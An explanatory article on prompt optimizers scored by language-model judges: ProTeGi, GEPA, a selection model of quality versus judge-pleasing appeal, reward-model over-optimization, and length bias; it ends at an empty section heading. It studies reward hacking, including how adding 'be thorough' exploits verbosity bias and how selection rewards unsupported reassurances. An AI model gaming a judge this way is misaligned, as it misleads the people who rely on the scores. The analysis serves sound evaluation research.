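# What language-model judges select for when they score prompts

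## How does a language-model judge decide which prompts survive?

A prompt is the written instruction that a language model receives along with its input. Small changes in wording can change the output a great deal, and people have mostly found good wordings by trial and error. In automatic prompt optimization, a program called a prompt optimizer writes new versions of a prompt, tries each one on sample inputs and keeps the versions whose outputs score best. Each version it tests is a candidate prompt, and the language model that follows the prompt to produce outputs is the task model.

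A few lines of code can score answers to a multiple-choice question but not replies to an angry customer. For tasks like the latter, developers often use another language model, the judge, which reads the outputs and returns a number or picks the better of two. The resulting judge score determines which candidate prompts survive. Task performance is how well the outputs do the intended job, measured independently of the judge that selected the prompt. It may rise along with the judge score, but the judge score may also rise without it.

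### The loop

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, a study of what makes prompt optimizers work, set out a plain version of the procedure:

1. Someone writes a starting prompt, which can be a rough draft.
2. The task model answers a fixed set of sample inputs under that prompt. A scorer, either a formula or a judge, marks each output, and the average becomes the prompt's score.
3. A further language model, the optimizer model, receives the current prompt with a few of the failed outputs and writes a new candidate prompt.
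4. The task model answers the same inputs under the candidate, and the scorer marks those outputs too.
5. If the candidate's average beats the best so far, it takes over as the current prompt. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

In the prompt experiments, the budget covers eight evaluations, one for the starting prompt and one for each of seven candidates. The winning prompt is then tested on a held-out set of examples that were not used in the search.

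Step 5 matters because, whatever the task, the prompt that wins one round becomes the text that the next round edits. Yang and Shi compared this loop with one that returns to the starting prompt every round. Editing the survivor raised held-out accuracy by an average of 0.238, on a scale from 0 to 1, over seven tasks. The gain probably won't be as large on every task, because most of these seven hid rules that the optimizer had to recover from feedback, which favours building on earlier edits.

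Optimizers differ in how many candidates they keep. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search on prompts and other problems. The search draws its parents from the top fifth of the pool, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

### Fixed metrics and judges

Zhang and colleagues scored their prompts with formulas. For dialogue summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an output's word sequence matches a human-written summary. For simplified sentences they used SARI, which also compares the output with human-written text. When each question has one right answer, the score can be simpler. The optimizer in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) ran for three rounds and kept the prompts with the highest accuracy on a validation set.

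Fixed metrics also have flaws. ROUGE-L, for example, gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. But anyone can read the formula, the same output always gets the same score, and confident wording raises the score only if the reference contains the same words.

Much of what people want from language models has no such formula. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that rule-based programs can hardly assess answers to open-ended questions, and that overlap measures like ROUGE also fail on them. People can assess such answers, but this takes time and money. Netflix has a system that writes short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced hundreds of thousands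 of distinct explanations a week, too many for human raters to read, so language-model judges assessed them.

A judge can do its work in three ways.

In **rubric scoring**, the judge reads one output and grades it against stated criteria. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge explain its reasoning, then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This takes little compute because the judge reads each output only once. Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

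**Choice between two outputs.** The judge sees two answers to the same input and picks one or declares a tie. A prompt's score is its win rate. An automated benchmark in the appendix of *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used this method to score models. The judge compared each model with one fixed baseline on 350 inputs, twice per input with the order of the answers reversed, because judges tend to favour one position. Each model's 700 comparisons earned 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and none for a loss, and a decisive win or loss counted three times. Using a fixed baseline also saves money, because ten candidates need only ten pairings, while comparing them all with each other takes 45. Pairwise judging doesn't need reference answers, and *REprompt* (2026) describes an optimizer that works without them by having a judge compare the outputs of rival prompts. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and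 colleagues (2026) remark that the signal from another label-free method is only as good as the model doing the evaluating.

**Comparison with a reference answer.** The judge also receives a correct answer, or an example of a good one, and grades the output against it. This helps most when the judge might not know the answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics problems in 2023, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Later judges are much stronger, but the reason for supplying a reference is the same. Somebody has to produce the references, though, and many good replies to a customer's email may look nothing like the reference.

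Developers can combine these. The *Chatbot Arena* benchmark, for instance, gave its judge a reference answer along with each pair.

### ProTeGi: criticism drives the edits

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method in which a "gradient" is a paragraph of criticism. The term comes from neural network training, where a gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's numbers.

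The program runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 examples and collects the errors. It shows a language model four errors at a time and asks for reasons the prompt could have led to them. For each reason, it asks the model to rewrite the prompt to fix that problem. It then asks for two paraphrases of each rewrite, in case a different wording of the same idea works better. The program samples eight of these rewrites and paraphrases for each parent prompt, tests them, and carries the best four into the next round. Most of the experiments ran for six rounds.

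Testing every successor on every example would cost too much, so ProTeGi treats selection as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried picks, at each step $t$, the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples already spent on it, and $c$ sets how much to favour prompts with few trials. Promising candidates get more tests, and neglected ones get another look now and then.

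The written criticism of a prompt can be wrong. One starting prompt told the model to detect jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. The model missed a message that asked for child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt told the model to classify messages about child grooming, which is a different task. The optimizer doesn't screen out such rewrites before scoring them, and uses the scores to discard them.

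The score in these experiments was F1, a standard accuracy measure for yes-or-no labels, so a prompt for the wrong task would score poorly and be dropped. Pryzant and colleagues note that other metrics could replace F1 for tasks like summarization or chatbot design. A language-model judge can supply the score $Q(p)$ without any change to the algorithm, but the check on a bad rewrite is then the judge's opinion.

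### GEPA: reflection and a varied pool

The optimizer in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses richer feedback and a different rule for which prompts survive. It splits the examples into a learning set and a validation set, which it uses for selection. In each round, it takes one prompt from its pool and runs it on three learning examples. A feedback function returns a score for each output, along with text such as compiler error messages or the rubric items that the output failed. The optimizer model reads the prompt, the task model's working, the scores and the text, then analyzes what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt. The optimizer tests this version on the same three examples. If the average score improves, it adds the new version to the pool and runs it on the whole validation set.

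GEPA records the best score that any candidate has reached on each validation example. A candidate that holds the best score on at least one example stays eligible as a parent for new prompts, unless another candidate does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. GEPA is more likely to pick eligible candidates that lead on more examples. This rule is meant to keep the search from getting stuck, since a prompt with a mediocre average may contain the one technique that solves a hard case. In a test on four tasks, it improved on the starting prompt by about twice as much as always editing the candidate with the highest average. When the search ends, however, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

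### Two routes from judge to prompt

A judge can affect a prompt in two ways. Its scores decide which candidates survive, and its comments, if the optimizer model sees them, shape the candidates that model writes next. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA separates these roles, using validation scores only to select candidates and feedback on learning examples to edit them. Scoring accounts for most of GEPA's cost. Yang and Shi counted tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, and found that reflection took between 2% and 15% of the total on their tasks, while checking candidates took the rest.

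The comments can still have a large effect, because text from the feedback can end up in the prompt. GEPA instructs its optimizer model to copy niche facts about the task from the feedback into the new prompt. Yang and Shi added a one-sentence version of this instruction to their own, simpler loop. On a task that involved sorting bank customers' queries into twelve categories whose names appeared only in the feedback, the added sentence raised held-out accuracy from 0.372 to 0.856. On another task, where the starting prompt already listed every option, it lowered accuracy by 0.061.

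The text in those experiments was information about right answers, and copying it was mostly a good idea. A judge's comments can contain such information, but they can also contain preferences, for instance that a reply "could be warmer". An optimizer model has no sure way to distinguish information about the task from the judge's preferences.

Kong and colleagues had a related problem at Netflix. When their judge rejects a faulty explanation, the system includes the judge's written reason in the request for the next draft. It does this up to three times, then drops the explanation. A wrong reason therefore spoils the revision even when the judge was right to reject the draft, so they tuned their judges to match human raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. In prompt optimization, the judge's comment can affect more than one piece of text, because it can become an instruction that governs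 every later output.

The first route can also be used on its own and count for only part of the selection score. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models* (Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown, 2025) gave a measured task score 75% of the weight in selection and a language-model critic 25%. The critic rated the prompt's wording without seeing the outputs, so it could favour a well-phrased prompt but not directly reward good answers.

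### A customer-service prompt over two rounds

A hypothetical shop wants a model to answer its email, and the starting prompt is "Reply politely to the customer." The three test emails are from a customer who wants to return a coat after 40 days, one whose parcel is nine days late, and one who needs a copy of an invoice. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, using a rubric that includes the shop's rules. The shop accepts no returns after 30 days and gives a $10 credit when a parcel is more than seven days late. These rules resemble some of the policies in a customer-support task that Yang and Shi built.

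| Candidate prompt | Coat | Parcel | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: reply politely | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Round 1, A: adds the two rules | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Round 1, B: rewords the start | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Round 2, C: adds thanks, numbered steps and a reassuring close | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Round 2, D: cites a rule only where it applies | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |

Under the starting prompt the task model promises a refund for the coat and forgets the credit for the parcel. The judge's comments name both mistakes, and the optimizer model writes candidate A, which contains the missing rules. Candidate B only rephrases. A wins, although its reply about the invoice now drags in the returns policy, which nobody had asked about. (GEPA would keep the starting prompt in its pool at this point, since it still leads on the invoice.)

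In round two, the judge writes that the replies are correct but abrupt, and that the invoice reply wanders. The optimizer model writes candidate C to address the first comment and D to address the second. C has the higher average score, so it survives and D is discarded.

The average has risen from 5 to 7 to 8. With the first rise, the replies began to follow the shop's rules, which a clerk could verify. The second rise is harder to interpret. Perhaps numbered steps help customers, and fewer of them write back. But the reply about the parcel now ends by assuring the customer that it will arrive shortly, which nobody at the shop knows to be true. The last column doesn't show whether a higher score reflects more helpful replies or unsupported assurances. To find out, the shop would need a measure independent of this judge, such as how many replies make promises the shop can't keep, or how many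 customers have to write a second time. Any prompt selected by a judge raises the same question of whether task performance improved when the judge score rose.

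## Why would selection favour what pleases the judge?

In the shop's second round, candidate C beat candidate D by 0.7 points, and the scores alone could not show how much of that lead came from better replies. A simple model of the judge score gives a rough idea of how much of a winning margin to expect from quality rather than from other things that affect the score.

### Quality, appeal and luck

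Write a candidate prompt's judge score as

$$S = Q + B + e$$

$Q$ is quality, the average score that an unbiased judge would give the prompt's outputs across all the task's possible inputs. (In ProTeGi's formula, $Q$ stood for an average score so far.) $B$ is biased appeal, the extra points that this judge gives on average for traits that don't make outputs better, such as a reassuring close. A prompt that leads to blunt replies may have a negative $B$. The last term, $e$, is chance error, which can add or remove points because the test happened to contain easy or hard emails, or because the judge's marks for the same reply vary slightly.

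*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers one account of why judges have a $B$ at all. According to its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", people care about many things in an answer, but an evaluator reduces them to one number. Very different outputs can then get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks valid. The score also reflects easily detected traits, such as length and formatting, better than subtle ones. The hypothesis is a way of organizing many observations, and nobody has proved it.

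Suppose an optimizer writes $n$ candidates, tests each one and keeps the one with the highest $S$. Suppose also that the three parts vary independently across candidates, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

1. The best of $n$ normal draws lies, on average, $i(n)$ standard deviations above the mean. Here $i(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The winner's score therefore beats the average candidate's by $i(n)\,\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of $S$.
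2. Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its share of the variance of $S$.

The expected gain in quality is therefore

$$i(n)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}$$

and the gains in appeal and luck have the same form, with $\sigma_B^2$ or $\sigma_e^2$ on top. The second step is a standard property of normal variables. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof for a true value measured with independent noise, which here would be $B + e$.

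Suppose the standard deviations of quality, appeal and luck are 1, 2 and 1. The variances, 1, 4 and 1, add up to 6, so $\sigma_S$ is about 2.45. With ten candidates, the winner's score is about 3.8 points above average, of which about 0.6 is quality, 2.5 is appeal and 0.6 is luck. Appeal makes up two-thirds of the gain because it makes up two-thirds of the variance.

The developer now tests the winner on a held-out set, with the same judge. The part of its lead that came from luck disappears, because the new examples are unrelated to the old ones, but the part that came from appeal remains, because the judge rewards the same traits in the new replies. The lead shrinks from 3.8 points to 3.1, and the developer might reasonably conclude that most of the improvement was real, although four-fifths of the remaining lead is appeal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*,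 makes the same point without the arithmetic. Testing on new inputs can expose a prompt that has memorized the old cases, but it can miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere.

### When does appeal crowd out quality?

Selection can act on a trait only if the candidates differ in it. If a judge adds two points to every reply, $B$ doesn't vary, and the ranking is the same as an unbiased judge's. Similarly, Wahi shows that when the highest-scoring of several outputs is picked, a constant error in the score can't make true quality fall as the number of outputs grows.

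A large bias in the judge may be harmless in a particular search, because its effect depends on how much $B$ varies, which depends on the candidates as well as the judge. If ten prompts all lead to three-sentence replies, even a strong verbosity bias barely affects which prompt is selected. The judge's comments can add variation, however. When the shop's judge called the replies abrupt, its comment created a difference in warmth between the candidates, and its scores then rewarded the warmer one.

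The table starts from the illustration above and changes one assumption in each later row. All figures are expected gains over the average candidate, in points.

| Case | Score | Quality | Appeal | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates, independent parts | 3.77 | 0.63 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
| A hundred candidates | 6.14 | 1.02 | 4.09 | 1.02 |
| No chance error | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0 |
| No bias | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
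| Quality and appeal correlate at +0.6 | 4.46 | 1.17 | 2.76 | 0.53 |
| Quality and appeal correlate at −0.6 | 2.92 | −0.16 | 2.27 | 0.81 |

Testing more candidates raises every gain by the same factor. Testing each candidate on more examples shrinks $e$, since four times as many examples halve its standard deviation, but it doesn't change $B$. Even eliminating chance error would raise the quality gain only from 0.63 to 0.69, and it would raise the appeal gain too, because the score would still be biased. Removing the bias would help quality far more.

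The last two rows drop the assumption that quality and appeal are unrelated. If their correlation is $\rho$, the gain in quality becomes

$$i(n)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}{\sigma_S}$$

When the correlation is positive, prompts with better outputs also tend to get higher scores from the judge for irrelevant reasons. The bias then helps, because the traits that the judge rewards help predict quality. At +0.6, the gain in quality is slightly larger than with an unbiased judge and the same amount of noise.

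When the correlation is negative, the traits that raise the judge's score tend to make the prompt worse at its task. Padding can make an answer hard to find, and a confident tone can disguise the task model's guesses. At a correlation of −0.6, the chosen prompt is about 0.16 points worse than the average candidate but scores about 2.9 points higher, so it looks to the developer like a clear improvement.

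In this model, quality falls only if $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_Q/\sigma_B$, which is −0.5 here. If appeal varies less than quality, no correlation is negative enough to make quality fall. Quality therefore falls only when the bias varies a lot and conflicts strongly with the task. A bias unrelated to quality is less harmful because it mostly wastes search effort.

The formula covers one choice from one batch, but most optimizers edit the winner and choose again. If the spreads stayed the same, three rounds of ten candidates would add about 1.9 points of quality and 7.5 of appeal. The spreads will probably change, because once a prompt contains all of the shop's rules, new candidates have little quality left to add but can still become warmer. If the standard deviation of quality dropped to 0.3 and nothing else changed, another round would add about 0.06 points of quality and 2.7 of appeal.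 These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of an optimizer, but they are a reason to be more suspicious of gains in late rounds than in early ones.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimized reward models

According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models, and their experiments are the reference point for later work on optimizing against a learned score.

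Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each output a numerical score, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model does much the same job as a judge. Measuring how far its scores drift from people's opinions would have taken a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

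Next they optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's parameters. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They described the curves with simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from the original model's. The gold score, relative to where it started, was approximately

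$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it began at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. With a larger proxy or more training data, optimization produced better gold scores and less over-optimization.

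An example from the paper's appendix, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what the proxy was rewarding. A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It picked a description of a tornado from a hundred answers, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. It picked a pothole from 30,000, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

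The model $S = Q + B + e$ can't produce such a curve if its parts are normally distributed, because expected quality is then a linear function of the score. Gao and colleagues similarly observed that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, only by less. They attributed most of the downturn to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and strong selection then finds answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Appeal and quality can therefore be positively correlated among ordinary candidates but negatively correlated among extreme ones.

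The experiments are limited evidence about judges. The gold standard was another model, so the study didn't cover cases where people approve of the wrong things. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues considered them too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. The scores came from trained reward models rather than prompted judges, and the experiments didn't involve rewriting prompts. They show that a learned score can keep rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse, but they don't show when a prompt optimizer would start to do harm.

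### Quality need not fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses selection at inference time, which means choosing among outputs after training has finished, and compares it with the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In the same way, the highest-scoring output is likely to be one that the scorer has overrated.

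To see how their result works, sort all the outputs that a model might write by proxy score, and let $u$ be an output's position in that order, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let $r(u)$ be the true quality of the output there. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where the factor $n u^{n-1}$ puts more and more weight near the top as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues proved that if true quality is bounded, $f$ has at most one turning point. With smooth $r$, its behaviour at the two ends of the ranking determines the overall shape.

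| Lowest-scoring outputs: as score rises, quality | Highest-scoring outputs: as score rises, quality | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | quality keeps improving |
| rises | falls | quality improves, then declines |
| falls | rises | quality declines, then improves |
| falls | falls | quality declines from the start |

A made-up case shows how little disagreement it takes. Let $r(u) = u - u^{100}$. Quality then rises with the judge's ranking until roughly the top 5% of outputs and drops to zero at the very top. The integral gives

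$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$$

An output picked at random has an expected quality of 0.49. The output the judge scores highest has an expected quality of 0.82 when chosen from 10, 0.49 from 100, and 0.09 from 1,000. A judge like this would look excellent in an ordinary test of agreement with people, because it ranks about 95% of outputs in the right order.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar setup from 60,000 responses to one request, with a proxy that matched the true reward except at the top. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, plain best-of-$n$ reduced true reward. A softer rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, gave about 10% more true reward from around 50 samples onward. In a second experiment, they trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. When the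 proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

The paper calls reward hacking "inevitable", and Wang and colleagues describe over-optimization as "a structural guarantee". Both phrases are stronger than the theorem, which allows quality to improve without end. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out a quality curve that changes direction more than once.

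The best-of-$n$ result assumes independent draws from a fixed source. That is a reasonable approximation when an optimizer model writes a batch of rewrites of one starting prompt and the judge picks one. It is a poor approximation for GEPA or any other loop that edits the prompts that survive selection, because earlier scores change the source of later candidates. For such loops, the four shapes are a useful guide to what might happen, but no one has proved that they are the only possibilities.

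### From weights and outputs to prompts

Wahi compares three ways of raising a score: changing a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt. A defect in the scorer can affect all three. If a scorer rewards length without checking correctness, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest outputs, and a prompt optimizer can add an instruction to elaborate. The paper offers proofs, a small numerical example and an interpretation of published cases, but no new language-model experiments. In one of those cases, a new prompt in a production system raised the judge's pass rate with no gain in precision.

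For weights, there is a close parallel to the split between quality and appeal in Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an economics paper. It writes the reward for an output as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the true acceptability of the output, $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how well the reward matches the goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its usual mathematical form, multiplies the original probability of each output by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

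Gans derived how this affects quality. Outputs of quality $q$ gain weight from the factor $\exp(\alpha q/\lambda)$ and from the average of $\exp((1-\alpha)s/\lambda)$ among outputs of that quality. If the spurious feature $s$ is unrelated to $q$, the second factor is the same at every level of quality and cancels out, so training still improves quality, though more slowly than a perfect reward would. If poor outputs tend to have more of the spurious feature, the second factor raises their relative weight, and with a small $\lambda$ it can outweigh the first. The correlation in the prompt model has a similar effect. Gans's result is proven for a reward split in this way, but it applies to prompts only by analogy, because a new instruction doesn't reweight outputs by this formula.

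The distance a system has moved from its starting model is an unreliable guide to how much of its score to distrust. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did to get similar results, so they advised against using KL to compare the two methods. A system can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

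Wahi uses an example with three possible outputs to prove that the judge's overrating depends on the direction in which a method moves the system, as well as the distance. The starting system produces each output a third of the time. All three are worthless, but the judge scores the second 1 and the others 0, so it overrates the system by 1/3 on average. One method can move the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of about 0.280. This moves the system away from the overrated output, so the judge never overrates it by more than the original 1/3. Another method can move the probabilities to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of only 0.013, less than a twentieth of the first. But this moves the system towards the overrated output, and the average overrating rises to 0.40.

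A small KL divergence can still limit how much the average overestimate changes. If the judge's error always lies within a range of width $M$, the change is at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With true and judged scores both between 0 and 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 caps the change at 0.2. Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the other's. Neither result gives a general ranking of training, selection and prompting, because the first is only an upper bound and the second applies only when one method can produce everything the other can. Even then, a search may never find the worst case.

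A second numerical example compares simplified versions of the three methods on five possible outputs. The starting system has an average true quality of 0.31. When the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, the stand-in for training reaches 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. The stand-in for prompting can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount, and it ends at 0.60. Wahi then changes the judge so that it overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. The prompting stand-in now ends with a true quality of 0.04 and a judge score of 0.87. These exact calculations show that a more limited method is not always safer, but they describe an invented system and don't show how often real prompts fail.

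A training penalty on KL divergence restricts behaviour directly, so the bound above applies to it. In prompt optimization, a cap on the number of edits restricts only the text. The size of a text change does not reliably indicate its effect on behaviour, since one added line can change every reply. Wahi therefore treats the edit cap as a functional analogy to the KL penalty, with a similar purpose but without its guarantee.

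The equation $S = Q + B + e$ applies directly to prompts if the optimizer picks the best of a batch and the parts are roughly normal. But the standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1 were invented. For an actual judge, someone has to measure how many points a trait such as length or a confident tone adds when output quality stays the same.

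## How much do length, confident tone and formatting change a judge's score?

To isolate one trait, researchers build pairs of equally good answers that differ in that trait and in as little else as possible. An unbiased judge should pick each side about equally often or call a tie, so a steady preference for one side measures $B$, the biased appeal. Other tests give the trait to a wrong answer and remove it from a right one, to see whether it can outweigh a mistake. The same trait can have a large effect on one kind of test and very little on the other.

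### Length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows verbosity bias in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline answers also came from GPT-4 Turbo, so that model scored 50% with an ordinary prompt. Adding "Answer with as much detail as possible" to the prompt raised its win rate to 64.3%, while asking for answers as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information lowered it to 22.9%. The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older version of GPT-4 scored without it.

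An instruction about style can also change the content, so these shifts are not pure bias. A very short answer, for example, may omit something the reader wanted. Even additions that look harmless can have large side effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) appended a set of generic rules to one small model's prompts, and the number of answers that passed checks on citations and content dropped from 26 of 30 to 9.

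Dubois and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the part of the win rate that came from length alone. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the chance that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent each model's overall quality, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Because the tanh function levels off, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76% of the maximum length bonus, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 96%. To remove the effect of length, the paper sets the middle term to zero and recalculates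 the win rate.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is fairly weak support for the correction, because its p-value of 0.07 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold and the voters may favour long answers themselves.

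Later judges don't all lean the same way. In tests from spring 2025, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of each pair (so self-preference shouldn't matter): a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expansion, averaging 178, that was supposed to add words but no new facts. In 16 pairs the "expansion" came out shorter than the original, so Soumik counted which answer was actually longer. The bias score is

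$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer}) - P(\text{judge picks the shorter})$$

If a tie counts as half a win, the longer answers' win rate is $(1+b)/2$, the kind of number a prompt optimizer would receive. For a second test, Soumik cut each of 25 full answers to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version really was more complete.

| Judge | Bias score for longer answers | Win rate of longer answers | Chose complete over truncated |
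|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | 100% |

With only 50 pairs, sampling error can move a bias score by roughly 0.25 in either direction. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured the longer answers and Gemini Flash probably did. Claude leaned the other way, but its score and GPT-4o's are both compatible with no preference at all. (One passage in the paper says that every judge preferred concise answers. It appears to be a leftover from an earlier calculation that confused the longer answer with the one shown first.)

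The truncation test shows why a judge shouldn't simply ignore length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) offers one account of how length and quality overlap. It divides what makes an answer win a comparison into two parts. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass. A reply to the customer with the 40-day-old coat is better if it explains the 30-day rule and mentions what the customer can still do, and this takes more words than a bare refusal. Comparing only answers of similar length, as the paper proposes, removes the advantage of padding but also that of a fuller answer.

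The more informative answer isn't always the better one, though. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that assess answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, so a judge that always picked it without looking at the image would have scored 68%. The judges' actual accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance.

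In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report results that seem to contradict much of this. They ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, or practically zero. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models.

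I doubt that newer models explain it.

GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both from spring 2024, also had correlations below 0.01. The three judges that leaned towards longer answers in Soumik's test were among the 21, with correlations between 0.0009 and 0.0025. The results probably differ because MT-Bench answers come from several models and vary in quality as well as length. A correlation across them doesn't hold quality constant, so it can hide a lean towards longer answers. Comparing candidate prompts is closer to Soumik's test, because a single task model writes all the outputs. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their result, because they used one comparison template and switched off the reasoning mode of the models that have one.

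Adding a phrase like "be thorough" to a prompt is enough to exploit verbosity bias. Asking for brevity works less reliably. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often used more words than necessary even when explicitly asked to be concise.

### Confident tone and authority

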